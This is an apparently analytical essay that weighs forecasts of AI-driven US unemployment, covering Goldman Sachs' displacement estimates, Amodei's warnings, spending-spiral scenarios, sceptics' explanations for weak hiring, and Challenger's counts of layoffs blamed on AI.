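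In the formula, doubling the speed of adoption has the same effect as doubling the number of people displaced. Speed is still the bigger risk, partly because it could vary more. The top of Goldman's range for displacement is only about twice its baseline, whereas nothing in the economics rules out adoption in three years instead of ten. Displacing the same 6.5% of workers would raise unemployment by 2 points if it happened over three years, but by only 0.2 points over thirty.

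Speed also affects how long people are out of work. If two million office workers are looking for jobs in the same year, they compete with one another, and their lost wages reduce spending at other businesses. In Axios' *AI is not to blame for labor market woes (yet)* (2025), Briggs called the displacement of 6–7% over a decade "relatively benign" and probably too small to reduce total demand much. That is less reassuring if the transition takes five years. If faster displacement also lengthened the average time out of work from 0.9 to 1.2 years, the unemployment rate would rise by about 1.6 points instead of 1.2.

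A ten-year transition may not proceed at a steady pace. Companies usually adopt new technology slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. If half of the displacement fell within three of the ten years, unemployment would be about 1 percentage point higher during those years. Briggs said in March that the effects would be "much larger" if adoption were frontloaded. The bank's warning that AI could add up to 0.3 points to unemployment in 2026 was a modest, one-year case of the same problem.

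### From 6–7% to 9%

In June 2026 Briggs raised the forecast to about 9% of workers, or 15 million people. The earlier figure was roughly 11 million, according to Fortune (2026). The increase came mainly from a change in what the bank was counting, though headlines presented it as a more pessimistic view of AI.

PYMNTS's *Goldman Sachs Says AI Will Eliminate 15 Million US Jobs* (2026) reported that the old method estimated the stock of unemployed workers, while the new one estimates the flow of workers out of their jobs. Displaced workers who soon find another job or retire count toward the flow but add nothing lasting to the stock. The new method should therefore produce a larger estimate even if AI has the same effect on the economy.

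Under the new method, each 1% productivity gain from technology raises job destruction by a total of 0.5 to 0.6 percentage points over the following two years. A 15% gain would therefore displace 7.5% to 9% of workers. Briggs used the top of this range in October, when he wrote that "up to" 9% of workers could lose their jobs. Miami Herald's *Goldman Sachs sends strong wake-up call to Americans on AI job impact* (2026) attributed the 15 million figure to a ratio of about half a point, but that ratio would give fewer than 13 million.

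The productivity assumption stayed at 15%, and the unemployment forecast hardly changed. On the Goldman Sachs podcast in June, Briggs still expected the unemployment rate to rise by less than one percentage point in any given year. If displaced workers are out of work for 0.92 years (about 11 months), as in the earlier reconstruction, displacing 0.9% of workers a year raises the rate by 0.8 points. If the rise is still 0.6 points, the average time out of work must be eight months. The shorter time fits the change of method better, because many of the newly included workers found other work quickly.

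Briggs' October note added that each 1% gain in productivity had also lowered the hiring rate by about 0.2 percentage points, which for a 15% gain means a further 3% drag on employment. Slower hiring mostly affects people who don't yet have the job, such as graduates looking for their first post, so the two figures don't add up to 12% of workers losing their jobs. These people count as unemployed while they look, but a formula based only on displaced workers leaves them out. The historical ratio of 0.3 to 0.4 should include them, since it measures the whole change in unemployment.

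Briggs also looked at 25 occupations that earlier technologies had hit especially hard, including typists, travel agents, meter readers and bank tellers. Employment fell by an average of 25% over five years, and by nearly 60% among photo processors. In 19 of the 25, workers left their jobs at a higher rate, with an average rise of 3.8 percentage points a year. Hiring slowed in only 13, by an average of 0.7 points. Technology therefore reduced employment in these occupations more through departures than through slower hiring, although departures include people who quit because they saw no future in the work.

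Briggs chose the occupations because technology had disrupted them, and treated the results as an upper limit for the jobs most affected by AI, so they are not a forecast for the average office worker.

The bank's wording also changed. Lichtenberg (2026), in *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*, pointed out that in June Briggs had described the 9% as workers who would be "reallocated to new positions", whereas the October note called them displaced. Both descriptions can be accurate, because the bank still expects nearly all of these workers to work again.

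### Why Goldman expects the rise to be temporary

Goldman's economists distinguish between permanent unemployment, which AI could cause if employers no longer need people for much of what they produce, and temporary unemployment, which lasts only while displaced workers look for new jobs. They consider permanent unemployment unlikely. Jan Hatzius, the bank's chief economist, has said that the unemployment rate in ten years is probably "not going to be that different" from 4.1%, its level when he made the forecast.

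Hatzius and colleagues' main argument is that technology creates occupations as well as destroying them. They cited a study of census data by the economist David Autor and co-authors, which found that 60% of workers were in occupations that did not exist in 1940. The bank concludes from this that new occupations account for more than 85% of employment growth since then. Some, such as web design, came directly from new technology. Technology also raised incomes, and people spent part of the extra money on health care, education and restaurant meals.

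The January note gave more recent examples, which Edwards quoted. More than 6 million Americans work in computer-related occupations that did not exist 30 to 40 years ago, and another 8 to 9 million work in jobs that depend on the gig economy, e-commerce, content creation or video games.

This is good evidence that people displaced by technology eventually find other work, but much weaker evidence about how soon. Those 14 to 15 million jobs roughly equal the number of workers Goldman now expects AI to displace, but some of the jobs took decades to appear, and the bank expects the displacement to happen in one decade. The 85% figure also does not show that technology caused most of the employment growth. The number of workers rose largely because the population did, and many of those people would have worked in old occupations without the new ones.

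Briggs' second argument, made on the podcast, is that the US economy creates about 30 million jobs a year, and creating them just 5% faster would be more than enough to absorb the workers AI displaces. That 5% comes to 1.5 million jobs a year, or 15 million over ten years. But other people already fill those 30 million jobs, many after losing or leaving one of the 29 million jobs that disappear each year. Displacing 1.5 million more workers a year would raise job destruction by about 5%, so job creation would have to speed up by about as much just to keep pace. High turnover makes that increase easier to imagine but wouldn't cause it. In 2025, the economy created only 181,000 more jobs than it lost, so even a small rise in job losses alone would have reduced total employment.

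The third argument is that people will remain better than AI at some kinds of work. Briggs and Dong doubted that higher unemployment would be permanent as long as human labour kept "a competitive advantage in certain aspects of production". As Faster, Please! noted, the bank was writing about AI that automates particular tasks inside companies, not artificial general intelligence, which could replace people in every kind of work. The forecast therefore depends on this advantage, which the economists assumed rather than found in their data. If people lost it, displaced workers would have fewer and fewer jobs to move to, and the average time out of work could grow far beyond 0.9 years.

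### Will AI displace workers at the old rate?

After estimating a 15% productivity gain, Goldman assumes that AI will displace about as many workers per point of productivity as earlier technologies did. The rest of the forecast depends on this assumption, which is its weakest step but has some support. The national and industry methods agree, and an extra 1.5 points of annual productivity growth has happened before. Briggs compares the displacement of 9% of workers with the late 1990s and early 2000s.

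Goldman's original model contains no fixed ratio between productivity and displacement. In 2023 Hatzius and colleagues calculated that AI would add 1.2 percentage points to annual productivity growth if it displaced nobody, 1.5 points if it displaced 7% of workers, and 2.4 points if it displaced many more. AI could therefore make the economy considerably richer with almost no displacement or with a great deal, depending on how much companies use it to assist workers rather than replace them. Using a ratio from history means assuming that companies will balance these two uses roughly as they did with computers and earlier machines.

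The forecast also depends on the historical period used to estimate the ratio. Hatzius and colleagues cited work by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, who found that technology displaced workers and created new work at roughly the same rate in the first half of the post-war period. Since the 1980s, displacement has been faster than the creation of new work. An average over the whole period could be too optimistic if AI resembles the more recent technologies.

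Acemoglu, who also appeared on the podcast, said that no general law of economics makes job creation match job destruction. He gave the example of men without a college degree, a considerably smaller share of whom now have jobs than in the past. His example weakens Goldman's finding that the effect on unemployment disappears after two years, because the unemployment rate also returns to normal if displaced workers give up looking for work.

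Acemoglu forecast net job losses of less than 2–4% over the next five years. That figure is not comparable to Goldman's 9%, which is the share of workers who must change jobs, because it counts only the losses that remain after new jobs are included. Goldman expects nearly all of the workers in its figure to find work. A net loss of 3% would mean roughly 5 million fewer jobs.

AI also affects many occupations at the same time. Goldman estimates that about two-thirds of US occupations are exposed to some degree. Photo processors displaced by digital cameras could retrain as bookkeepers or insurance clerks, because the cameras didn't affect those jobs. But if AI displaces a customer service representative, it could also do much of the work in the obvious alternative jobs. Displaced workers might therefore take longer to find new work, even if AI displaced people at the historical rate.

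Neil Thompson, who studies the economics of computing at MIT, gave several reasons on Goldman's podcast why AI might displace fewer workers than its abilities suggest. AI can attempt almost anything, but it is less reliable than a narrow tool such as a spreadsheet, which never multiplies two numbers wrongly. That makes AI easier to use as an assistant than for steps that nobody checks. It may also need private records that a company cannot easily give it, or cost more to run than it saves. Thompson added that companies had automated only a fraction of the routine tasks that people in the 1980s thought computers could take over.

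Thompson's research with Autor also suggests that a single ratio hides opposite effects. Satellite navigation took over the most expert part of a taxi driver's work, knowing the routes. Many more people could then do the job, so the number of drivers rose but their pay fell. Spell-checkers took over the least expert part of proofreading. Fewer people could do the work that remained, so there were fewer proofreaders and they earned more. If AI does the simple bookkeeping and leaves accountants with the difficult judgements, there may likewise be fewer accountants on higher pay. If it does the difficult part, there could be more accountants on lower pay.

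Goldman's 15% may be out of date. Hatzius and colleagues based it on AI that could handle tasks up to level 4, in the month that OpenAI released GPT-4. Current models can do many of the tasks that the report placed at level 6, such as studying international tax law or compiling data for a complex scientific report. In 2023 the economists estimated that AI of that ability would add 2.9 percentage points to annual productivity growth. At the historical ratios, this would displace about 15–17% of workers over ten years. But their model implied that the annual boost would be about half as large, or about 1.5 points, if adoption took twenty years.

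Applying the same ratios to each productivity estimate gives a wide range:

| Productivity gain over ten years | Workers displaced | Extra unemployment from each year's gain |
|---|---|---|
| 3% (Oxford Economics) | 1.5–1.8% | About 0.1 points |
| 15% (Goldman's forecast) | 7.5–9% | 0.45–0.6 points |
| 29% (Goldman's 2023 case for much more powerful AI) | 14.5–17.4% | 0.9–1.2 points |

Even in the last row, the annual effect is close to 1 point, because the table keeps the historical ratios and spreads the gain over ten years. A rise of 5 points would require about five times as much unemployment per point of productivity as in the past, far faster adoption, or some combination of the two. Carnegie Endowment's *The AI Labor Debate* likewise traces much of the disagreement among forecasters to how fast AI will improve and spread, and how quickly it will create new jobs. People who expect unemployment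 far above Goldman's forecast generally think AI will break with the historical pattern on both.

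## The case that unemployment will rise much further

The best-known forecast of mass unemployment from AI comes from Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In a May 2025 interview for Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, he said AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push US unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. He imagined a country that had cured cancer, balanced its budget and was growing its economy by 10% a year, but where "20% of people don't have jobs".

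Losing half of entry-level office jobs would not be enough to raise unemployment to 20%. The rate was a little over 4% at the time, so another 16% of the labour force would have to be out of work. For all of those workers to come from the lost entry-level jobs, such jobs would have to make up nearly a third of the labour force, and nobody who lost one could find any other work. The upper end of the forecast therefore depends on experienced workers losing their jobs too, or on the losses spreading from offices to the rest of the economy.

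Amodei has since changed emphasis more than once. *The Adolescence of Technology*, his January 2026 essay, called AI a "general labor substitute for humans", as Lichtenberg reported in *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained* (2026). By May he sounded more hopeful, arguing that if AI automates 90% of a job, people will focus on the other 10% and get about ten times as much done. But, as with the interior designers, that protects jobs only if demand rises as much as output per worker. If customers buy only three times as much, seven in ten jobs disappear.

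In June, Amodei returned to the warning in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He wrote that there was "a decent possibility" of lasting job loss despite everyone's efforts, and that this might be "an intrinsic property of the technology". He gave no unemployment rate or date. A month later Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, wrote that he did not expect AI to make unemployment noticeably higher within a year. Both could be right, because the five years in Amodei's original forecast run until May 2030.

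### Whether displaced workers find new jobs

Unemployment was 4.0% in early December 2026, so a rise to 10% would mean about 10 million more unemployed people. The formula that reproduced Goldman's forecast implies that AI would have to displace about 6.5% of workers every year to cause that rise, if displaced workers were out of work for 11 months on average. Goldman originally expected AI to displace that many in a decade. If displaced workers were out of work for two years on average, 3% a year would be enough. If they never found other jobs but kept looking, 6% in total would be enough.

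Unemployment could reach 10% even if AI displaces only as many people as Goldman forecasts, because those people might not find new work. Goldman expects nearly all of them to find it, on the grounds that technology has always created new occupations.

Amodei answers that AI can do the new jobs as well. In *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI*, a commentary on the January essay, Ojha explains that the jobs that would normally emerge involve cognitive work that AI is also well placed to do. The internet created work for web designers because computers could not design websites. If AI creates a need for people to check AI-written contracts, a later model may check them better. The history of new occupations shows that people keep wanting new things, but it doesn't guarantee that human workers will always make them.

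Retraining might not help either if AI improves faster than people can learn. In programming, AI went from mediocre to very strong within a few years. A paralegal who starts a two-year accounting course has to guess what accounting work AI will be able to do by the end of it. Ojha adds that AI might eventually displace people according to their general ability, not their profession, in which case changing professions would do little to protect them.

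Anthropic's Economic Policy Framework (2026) describes the evidence on traditional government retraining as mixed, though short courses linked to particular employers have raised incomes significantly. Those courses succeed by moving people into jobs that employers are struggling to fill. The United States has such shortages in health care and teaching, where much of the work must be done in person. Many displaced office workers could move into these jobs, but probably not at their old salaries, and somebody would have to pay for the extra nurses and teachers.

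### How soon AI could do all office work

According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Amodei wrote in January 2026 that if AI kept improving exponentially, it would be better than people "at essentially everything" within a few years. On 10 November, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its *AI 2027* scenario, estimated a 35–65% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028 (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*). The group wrote that such AI "can automate all white-collar work".

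Lifland and colleagues' main evidence was a report from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because AI was helping with the research. Lifland and colleagues calculate that if this faster pace merely continues, AI that can replace the best human AI researchers will probably exist by the end of 2027. All their forecasts assume that companies do not deliberately slow down.

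The group has both underestimated and overestimated the pace of AI progress. In August 2026, even its most aggressive model gave less than a 4% chance of so much acceleration by November. But Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the pace they had predicted, an estimate they later revised to about 75%. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts by different groups and found that most had underestimated progress. AI company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and developments they expected in six months tended to take six to 18 months. It is reasonable to take forecasts like these seriously and still expect events to happen later than predicted.

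However, the chance of mass unemployment by 2028 must be lower than the chance that AI capable of replacing researchers exists by then. Lifland and colleagues define such AI roughly as AI that a company would choose over a team of the best human researchers working without AI. A company with such a system might still get more done with both than with the AI alone, in which case it would have no reason to fire the humans.

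### Wages when machines can do the work

Economists have modelled what happens if machines can do everything that people can. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) treats machines as perfect substitutes for workers, which a simple formula can express:

*output = A × F(K, L + M)*

Here *A* is the level of technology, *K* is ordinary capital such as buildings, *L* is the number of workers, and *M* is the number of machines, measured by how many workers they could replace. *F* is the rule that turns these inputs into output. Because the formula adds workers and machines together, an employer has no reason to pay a person more than the equivalent machine costs.

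A common textbook version is *output = K^(1/3) × (L + M)^(2/3)*. If, for example, businesses install seven machines for every worker while everything else stays the same, the economy has eight times as much labour. Output quadruples, but the wage halves, and workers' share of national income falls from two-thirds to one-twelfth.

In practice companies would also put up more buildings and technology would improve, both of which raise wages. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) describes the outcome as a race between automation and capital accumulation. In its model, work consists of tasks of varying complexity, and technology automates increasingly complex ones. Wages may rise forever if people can always move on to enough harder tasks. But if there is a limit to how complex a task people can do, wages collapse once machines reach it, and they may start falling earlier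 if automation outpaces investment.

In a simple market model, anyone willing to work for the going wage finds a job, so falling wages cause unemployment only when they drop below the legal minimum or below what people will accept. Many of the people left without work would eventually stop looking, so the unemployment rate could understate how many had lost their jobs.

The usual reply to models like these is comparative advantage, the principle that each producer should do the work for which it gives up least. Suppose that in an hour an AI system can draft ten contracts or answer 20 customer calls, while a person can draft one contract or answer ten calls. The AI is better at both, but it gives up five contracts to answer ten calls, while the person gives up only one. A company that can't get enough AI to do all the work therefore does best to leave the calls to the person.

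People would still be useful, but they might not be able to live on the pay. The AI could answer those ten calls in half an hour. If it costs $4 an hour to rent, an hour of the person's work is worth at most $2, which is below the legal minimum wage. Comparative advantage protects jobs well only while computing power is scarce and expensive.

Anthropic has also modelled less complete automation in *What will our economic future look like?*, an interactive tool for exploring economic scenarios. Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) reported the results for 2030. If AI does 12% of tasks and mostly replaces workers, unemployment is 4.6%. If AI does nearly a third of the economy's work, unemployment is nearly 12%, even though the economy is 32% larger than it would have been without AI. AI's share of the work is less than three times as large in the second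 scenario as in the first, but the increase in unemployment from today's 4.0% is more than ten times as large.

These are scenarios, not forecasts. The model leaves out government responses, business cycles and financial disruption, according to Tom's Guide's *Anthropic modeled what AI could do by 2030*. Its 12% figure therefore doesn't depend on a collapse in spending.

### Why adoption could be slow and then sudden

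Anthropic's own researchers found that companies currently use AI for only a fraction of what it can do, as Angelo reported in *Anthropic just mapped out which jobs AI could potentially replace* (2026). McCrory likewise pointed out that Claude does not handle all the tasks of any occupation in the O*NET database. Someone still has to direct the system and catch its mistakes. If that remains true, the transition could take the ten years that Goldman assumes.

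Amodei expects it to be much faster. In the account Axios published in May 2025, companies stop advertising new jobs, then stop replacing people who leave, and then swap workers for AI agents, programs that carry out long pieces of work on their own. Most companies do this at about the same time. It could happen that way because jobs consist of many tasks. If AI can do nine of an insurance clerk's ten tasks, the insurer still needs some clerks. Once AI can also do the tenth, the insurer may need none, and its competitors have to follow or charge more.

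Insurers have different records, computer systems and legal obligations, so AI would not become able to do a clerk's whole job at every insurer at the same time. An insurer whose AI does nine out of ten of a clerk's tasks can also manage with fewer clerks, unless it sells many more policies. Substantial job losses should therefore appear well before AI can do the whole job.

### The spending spiral

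Briggs did not expect displacement at Goldman's forecast pace to reduce total demand much. Citrini and Shah (2026) described the opposite case in *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, an essay that unsettled the stock market in February 2026. They asked what would happen if the optimists were right about AI and that was the problem. They wrote the essay as a memo from June 2028 and called it "a scenario, not a prediction" in a preface that OODA Loop's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* reproduced. In the scenario, unemployment has reached 10.2% by June 2028 and the S&P 500 has fallen 38% from its peak, according to Baseline Crypto's *Is the Global Intelligence Crisis a Crypto Opportunity*.

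In the scenario, companies replace office workers with AI, and those workers spend less. Other companies then lose revenue, so they buy more AI and cut more jobs to protect their profits. *《2028全球智能危机》深度研报* (2026), a Chinese summary of the essay, describes this loop as having "no natural brake".

Whether it has a brake depends on how many further jobs disappear for each job lost. If that number is *r*, then:

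*total jobs lost = jobs lost initially ÷ (1 − r)*

With *r* at 0.5, an initial loss of 5 million jobs becomes 10 million, about enough to reach Citrini's unemployment rate. With *r* at 0.8, it becomes 25 million. The spiral continues without limit only if *r* is 1 or more. Job losses among well-paid workers raise *r*, because losing a $150,000 salary takes more business from restaurants and builders than losing a $40,000 one. But well-paid people also tend to have savings, so they can put off cutting their spending.

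Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, replied to the essay within four days. The firm accused the essay of ignoring basic macroeconomics, Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*. An obvious economic objection is that others receive the money saved on wages and spend some of it. Suppose an employer replaces a worker on $100,000 with AI that costs $20,000. The AI company spends its $20,000 on chips, electricity and staff, and the other $80,000 becomes profit or lower prices. If the worker's household cuts spending by $70,000 and everyone who gained spends $55,000 more, total spending falls by only $15,000.

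Lower prices help most because they leave money with ordinary customers, who spend most of what they have. But lower prices depend on competition and take time. A household may cut its spending the same week someone is laid off, while an insurer may not reduce its premiums until the following year. Demand could therefore plausibly fall for a while, even if the gains and losses eventually balance.

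The Federal Reserve can respond by cutting interest rates, and Congress can borrow to support incomes. Anthropic's framework calls these measures "textbook countercyclical policy". It cites research showing that longer unemployment benefits during the Great Recession and the pandemic helped families keep up essential spending and did little to discourage them from looking for work. It also lists obstacles. Many states took months to set up emergency payments during the pandemic, and large deficits could limit what Congress is willing to spend. The United States also taxes labour more heavily than capital, so tax revenue falls if income shifts from workers to owners of capital.

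Amodei has suggested a "token tax" of perhaps 3% of what AI companies earn when people use their models. Raising $1 trillion a year this way would require about $33 trillion in AI revenue, roughly the size of the US economy today. A tax at that rate could not replace many salaries until AI companies had become enormous.

Income support can end the recession without restoring jobs if households spend their benefits and companies meet the extra demand with AI. If the spiral were the only problem, existing policy could probably contain it. The spiral becomes much more serious if AI is also a general substitute for labour, which is why Anthropic warns in its framework that retraining and job matching might then fail to restore full employment.

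### What should happen, and by when

The table shows how quickly unemployment would have to rise from 4.0% in December 2026 to meet each date, assuming a steady increase and a labour force of 170 million.

| Forecast or scenario | Unemployment rate | Date | More unemployed people each month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citrini and Shah | 10.2% | June 2028 | about 590,000 |
| Amodei in May 2025, low end | 10% | May 2030 | about 250,000 |
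| Amodei in May 2025, high end | 20% | May 2030 | about 660,000 |
| Anthropic's extreme scenario | nearly 12% | End of 2030 | about 280,000 |

For even the low end of Amodei's forecast to come true, the number of unemployed people would have to rise each month by about 15 times the 16,000 net job losses that Peng estimated.

Amodei expects a sudden change, so if unemployment barely rose in 2027, that would be only weak evidence against the forecast. The evidence would be much stronger if unemployment were still about 4% at the end of 2028, because it would then have to rise six points in 17 months to reach 10% on time. In the Great Recession, unemployment took nearly two years to rise from 5% to 10%.

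Other signs should come earlier. Hiring should fall before layoffs rise, and *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) suggests that AI may already be slowing hiring, though hiring can slow for many other reasons. Unemployment should then rise faster in the occupations most exposed to AI than in others. A doubling of unemployment from 3% to 6% in the most exposed quarter of occupations would be comparable to the nationwide increase during the Great Recession.

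In its framework, Anthropic also recommends watching wages, underemployment, labour force participation and workers' share of national income. If AI is becoming a general substitute for labour, output should grow unusually fast while workers' share of income falls. Citrini's spiral would at first look like an ordinary recession, with falling sales and profits, but hiring would not pick up when spending recovered.

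## The case that AI explains little of the weak job market

Both sides agree that hiring is weak. Employers made 5.4 million hires in September 2026, or 3.4% of payrolls, according to *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (Lichtenberg, 2026). *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (AP, 2026) reports that employers cut slightly more jobs than they added that month. Sceptics think most of this weakness would have occurred without AI, because several other things were holding back hiring and most companies had not yet changed how they work.

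The sceptics are closer to Goldman than to Amodei. Goldman also blames tariffs and lower immigration for most of the slowdown, and its estimates of the net job loss from AI are no higher than 16,000 a month. The sceptics and Goldman differ mainly on whether AI caused even that small loss, and whether larger losses will follow.

### Other reasons for slow hiring

An importer that doesn't know what its goods will cost in six months can easily postpone hiring. Laying people off is a bigger step, because the company would have to recruit and train replacements if the government dropped the tariffs. Uncertainty over tariffs should therefore reduce hiring without causing many layoffs, which is what happened in 2025 and 2026. Allwork.Space (2025) reported in December that economists thought trade policy had made it harder for businesses to hire, especially small ones. But the same pattern would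 appear if companies were using AI to avoid replacing people who left.

Lower immigration could explain much of the low job growth, because it leaves companies with fewer workers to hire and fewer customers to serve. It doesn't explain well why people already in the country are taking longer to find work, since they face less competition from newcomers.

The federal government was also cutting jobs. Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report December 2025* (2026) attributed 293,753 planned cuts of federal employees and contractors in 2025 to the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting project. The whole economy gained only 181,000 jobs that year. Some of the planned cuts may never have happened, but even half of them would exceed Goldman's upper estimate of 120,000 jobs lost to AI in 2025.

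Interest rates and earlier over-hiring matter most for technology companies, where AI's effect should also be strongest. The Federal Reserve raised its main interest rate from near zero in early 2022 to more than 5% in 2023, which hurt companies that relied on cheap borrowing. Many had also hired heavily during the pandemic. Chris Martin, a researcher at the jobs site Glassdoor, said layoffs at healthy companies might be "a little bit of a hangover effect" from that period (Zillman, *‘AI-washing’ and ‘forever layoffs’*, 2026). Andy Challenger, chief revenue officer of Challenger, Gray & Christmas, also saw some industries correcting after the pandemic boom (Bloomberg, *US Companies Announce Most October Job Cuts in Over 20 Years*, 2025).

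These last two explanations get weaker with time. A company that hired too many people in 2021 has had five years to correct the mistake, and interest rates have fallen since 2023. If employment in software were still shrinking in 2028, it would be hard to blame hiring during the pandemic.

Taken together, the other causes are probably large enough to account for most of the slowdown, but that doesn't mean AI's share is zero.

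### What is left of a job when AI does part of it

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in a 2025 essay that AI is a "normal technology". They expect it to transform the economy over decades, as electricity and the internet did. Narayanan compares work to a sandwich whose meat is shrinking while its bun grows, Lichtenberg reported, because AI reduces the time people spend on the core task but increases the time they spend checking and supervising.

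Suppose an analyst needs eight hours to write a report and two to check it. AI cuts the writing to two hours, but checking now takes five because the analyst has to verify figures and sources the AI produced. The report takes seven hours instead of ten, a saving of 30%. Counting only the time saved on writing would give 60%.

The argument is weaker if AI can also do the checking. It partly can in programming, because software can run automatic tests on new code. But a person who knows the business usually has to check a sales forecast or a legal opinion, and that person remains responsible if it is wrong.

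Narayanan also expects AI to do for mental work what cranes did for physical work. People still build skyscrapers, but cranes now lift the steel. Workers whose whole job is a task that AI takes over could still lose that job.

Neil Thompson gave a more hopeful example on Goldman Sachs' podcast. He said AI might eliminate two roles in a team of five but make the other three people more productive, so that the business grows faster and hires again. As with the interior designers, rehiring takes a lot of extra demand. If three people can do what five did, the company has to sell two-thirds more before it needs five again.

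Daron Acemoglu, also on the podcast, considered routine office work the most vulnerable. He put the number of Americans in customer service and back-office jobs at 8 or 9 million, which is about 5% of the labour force. Physical tasks make up about half of the work in the US economy, and AI can't do most of them without much better robots. Automating jobs that depend on judgement, such as middle management, would require more capable AI agents. Where social contact matters, customers would also have to be willing to deal with a machine.

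If AI mainly threatens 5% of workers so far, it is unlikely to be the main reason for weak hiring across the economy. But Acemoglu still sees a risk to jobs. Even the lower end of his limit for net job losses, 2% or about 3.4 million jobs, equals about 40% of the customer service and back-office jobs he counted. He expected slightly more layoffs or slower hiring in exposed jobs in 2027, and larger losses over 10 to 15 years if companies keep investing more in AI that replaces workers than in AI that assists them.

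### Why companies change slowly

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, a November 2026 essay with fellow AI researcher Rishi Bommasani, Kapoor and Narayanan said their "normal technology" view does not depend on AI ceasing to improve. They expect AI's abilities to keep growing quickly, and they take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research. But they argue that the effects on society depend more on how fast people and organisations change.

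They also describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with verifiable answers and on open-ended ones. A computer can check a mathematical proof within minutes, but a company may not know for a year whether its marketing plan worked. AI can therefore make remarkable progress in mathematics without changing much at an insurance company's head office.

Acemoglu thinks companies are still waiting for reliable, easy-to-use applications built on general-purpose models, something like a Microsoft Office for AI. Without them, most employers can't use a general-purpose model to run a claims department, and individual workers and managers have to write their own prompts, which is slow and gives inconsistent results. He considers programming an exception, because the models are already good at it and programmers know how to find and fix the models' mistakes.

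Thompson expects large companies to automate before small ones. Setting up a system costs money however many people use it, so it pays off sooner for an insurer with 5,000 claims clerks than for one with five. Census Bureau figures fit this. Lichtenberg reported that more than half of workplaces with over 250 employees expect to be using AI within six months, while growth has slowed among those with fewer than ten.

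The same survey also contains some evidence against the sceptics. The share of workplaces using AI was 25.0%, 2.3 percentage points higher than businesses had predicted six months earlier. However, using AI in one business function is a much smaller change than reorganising the business around it.

The political writer Richard Hanania gave eight less respectable reasons for slow change in a November 2026 essay, explaining why a middle manager might keep employees whose work AI could do. The reasons include having people to boss around, having someone to share the blame with, and not wanting to feel like a bad person for cutting jobs. The list is partly a joke, but most people who have worked in a large office will recognise some of it.

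These motives protect current employees but do little for a graduate the manager has never met. If Hanania is right, AI should reduce hiring well before it causes layoffs, so low layoffs are weaker evidence against an AI effect than he suggests. Competition also limits how long managers can keep people they don't need, because a rival with a smaller payroll can charge less.

Thompson's research gives another reason to expect gradual change. He distinguished between "crashing waves", in which AI suddenly becomes able to do the work of a particular group, and "rising tides", in which it gets steadily better at many tasks. He mostly found rising tides, which workers and employers can see coming, though he conceded that this steady improvement can also be fast. This is evidence against Amodei's picture of companies replacing workers with AI almost all at once, but it doesn't rule out large job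 losses over several years.

### How Challenger counts layoffs blamed on AI

The best-known evidence against the sceptics is the number of announced job cuts for which employers name AI as a reason. Challenger, Gray & Christmas has tracked these cuts since 2023 and publishes the figures every month.

CME Group (2026), a futures exchange operator that publishes guides to economic data, explains that the report sorts company layoff announcements and draws on mass-layoff data from state labour departments. CME Group also points out that a "job cut" in these figures can be either a person losing a job or a vacancy or planned post that the company has decided not to fill. Some announced cuts never happen.

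The table below combines totals from Challenger's reports with figures from Eastern Mirror's *AI becomes top cause of US job cuts in 2026* (2026) and two articles in the trade magazine Human Resources Director, *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) and *AI job cuts near 21,000, the highest monthly total since May* (2026). The AI figures for January to April are approximate because they are rounded percentages multiplied by the monthly totals. The two-month figures are differences between running totals.

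| 2026 | Cuts blamed on AI | All announced cuts | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | about 7,600 | 108,435 | 7% |
| February | about 4,800 | 48,307 | 10% |
| March | about 15,200 | 60,620 | 25% |
| April | about 21,700 | 83,387 | 26% |
| May | 38,579 | 97,006 | 40% |
| June and July | 24,999 | 79,278 | 32% |
| August and September | 7,423 | 96,162 | 8% |
| October | 1,265 | 43,994 | 3% |
| November | 20,992 | 75,321 | 28% |

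Employers cited AI for more job cuts in May than in any month since Challenger began tracking it as a reason, according to Challenger, Gray & Christmas's *Challenger Report* (2026). By October the number had fallen by 97%, and in November it jumped again. The count moves this much because a few large employers can dominate a month, not because AI's usefulness changed.

Technology companies announced 38,242 job cuts in May, for all reasons. In November, consumer products companies announced the most, 16,807. That month Procter & Gamble said it would reduce its product-supply workforce by 20–30% by 2030, and named AI among the reasons. The *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026) lists 15,790 announced cuts in Ohio, where the company has its headquarters, up from 1,380 a year earlier. Procter & Gamble probably accounts for most of both the Ohio total and the consumer products total. If Challenger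 attributed the whole plan to AI, most of November's AI total comes from one company's plan for the next four years.

Goldman keeps its own count of layoffs that companies attribute to AI. In December, Dong and Briggs put the total at 208,000 from May 2023 to October 2026, Lichtenberg reported. That averages about 5,000 a month. Challenger's total since 2023 was about 193,000 by the end of October, so Goldman and Challenger must have classified some announcements differently.

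Both totals are small compared with the 1.6 million people employers laid off in September 2026 alone. Even May's record equaled only 2.4% of September's layoffs.

### Why the count can be too high

Zillman described two practices that the research firm Forrester calls "AI-washing". Some companies blame AI for layoffs made for other reasons. Others lay people off because they expect AI to save labour, though it has not yet done so.

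Companies are tempted to attribute layoffs to AI because "we are becoming more efficient" sounds better to investors than "we hired too many people" or "sales are weak". But AI layoffs are unpopular with employees and the public, so some companies have a reason to avoid mentioning AI. It isn't clear which incentive is stronger, and this could change from year to year.

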